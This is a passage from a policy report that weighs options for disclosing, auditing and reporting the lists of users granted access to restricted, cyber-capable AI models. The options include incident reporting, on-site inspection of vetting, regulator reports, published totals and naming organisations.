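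A list might also make people feel safer than they are. It would not include thieves, users of downloadable models or a spy with a real job at an approved bank. Feldman and colleagues accept that a hostile state could set up a front institution and that no access controls fully solve the insider problem. David Lindner, the security chief who thought a Mythos leak was bound to happen, said each addition to the group made a leak more likely. This objection is right, and the remedy is to be modest about what the list can do. It can help trace an incident and test a company's vetting, but it cannot show that nobody is misusing a model.

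### Judging the options

If only the developer sees the list of users, nobody outside can tell whether it vets people properly or favours its business partners. Keeping the list private is tolerable for the lower tiers. Daybreak Blue barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol completed advanced attack requests, so reporting all its users would expose many individuals for little benefit. Privacy is much harder to defend for Daybreak Red, GPT-6 Cyber or Anthropic's Specialized Access, because their users can do far more.

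A right to request entries imposes little burden, and the European Commission probably has one already. It creates no permanent copy, and having to state a purpose discourages speculative requests. But officials must first know there is something to ask about, which the CDC did not know in the Texas A&M case.

Access after an incident would fix much of that. The developer would have to report serious misuse or unauthorised access within a few days, even if nobody was harmed, hand over the relevant entries, and preserve logs that it might otherwise delete after 30 days. At present, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a developer may brief officials voluntarily, and such exchanges can be informal. Ansari notes that aviation separates accident reports from legal liability and investigators from regulators, because airlines might otherwise hide their mistakes. Of all the options, this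 one would have done the most about the forum group's access to Mythos. It still relies on the developer to notice incidents and report them honestly, so it needs protection for whistleblowers, including contractors.

Inspection on the developer's premises is the best way to test its vetting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with secure access to confidential information, partly so that companies do not assess themselves and partly because governments may lack the expertise. But a random sample of approvals would probably miss a front company. To look for one, cleared officials could check the full access list against their own watchlist at the developer's office and record only the matches. They would have to do this often, because one expansion can quadruple a list, as it did for Glasswing in June.

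A standing report to a regulator is worth having for the most dangerous tiers, because officials could compare lists from different companies, warn a developer about a particular customer and start an investigation at once. The report should list the organisations with access, the model and the safeguards lifted. The developer should send changes within days, since quarterly reports would repeat the delays that made the DEA's data so hard to use. Extending the report to every tier would give the regulator thousands of names that it would probably never look at, and one more database to protect.

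The AI cases give the least support to approval power. In June, its use excluded many organisations that Anthropic had already vetted, and nobody could see why. The pathogen register shows that prior approval can work when a law lists the grounds for refusal and people can appeal, but it covers fewer than 9,000 people. Feldman and colleagues would consider federal vetting for the riskiest biological tools, but concede that it would be the hardest of their options to carry out. A narrower power to block particular users would make better use of the government's intelligence. When the government restricts a model, De Mooy wants the developer to receive written reasons and an appeal to a different authority. Blocked users should have the same rights.

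Public totals would take little work to publish and would answer many of the complaints about fairness. Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that Anthropic already publishes the number of accounts it bans and appeals it processes, so similar figures for restricted models would be a small step. Useful figures would show applications, refusals, removals and successful appeals by tier, sector and country, with the typical wait for a decision. The publisher should merge very small categories, since an entry such as "one water company in Malta" would all but identify the company. Totals can also hide a great deal, as they did with the pharmacy in a town of 406 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that classification should cover the content of a decision record but not its existence. By the same principle, the public should at least know that a list exists, who keeps it and roughly how long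 it is, even if the names are secret.

Delayed publication suits lists that the government has chosen. Annex A lost its legal purpose four days after Lutnick signed the letter. Publishing it a year later would let people check for favouritism once the model was old. Officials could apply to withhold an individual name if they gave a reason. Names on companies' own lists stay sensitive for longer, so the delay for those lists should start when a customer's access ends.

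Naming organisations but not people is reasonable for large technology companies, several of which have named themselves. It would reveal little about them that an attacker could not guess, and it would show whether a developer's business partners were getting access before others. Naming a small utility carries more risk and benefits the public less. A complete list would also help attackers find the organisations missing from it, which might lack good defensive tools. A sensible rule would name the largest companies and anyone the government had selected, and let the rest choose whether to be named.

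Publishing the full list of who has access, including individuals' names, would have almost no benefit. There is good reason to make doctors' registrations easy to check, because patients and pharmacists need to know whether a doctor may prescribe oxycodone, but nobody outside a bank needs to know which member of its security team has access to Mythos.
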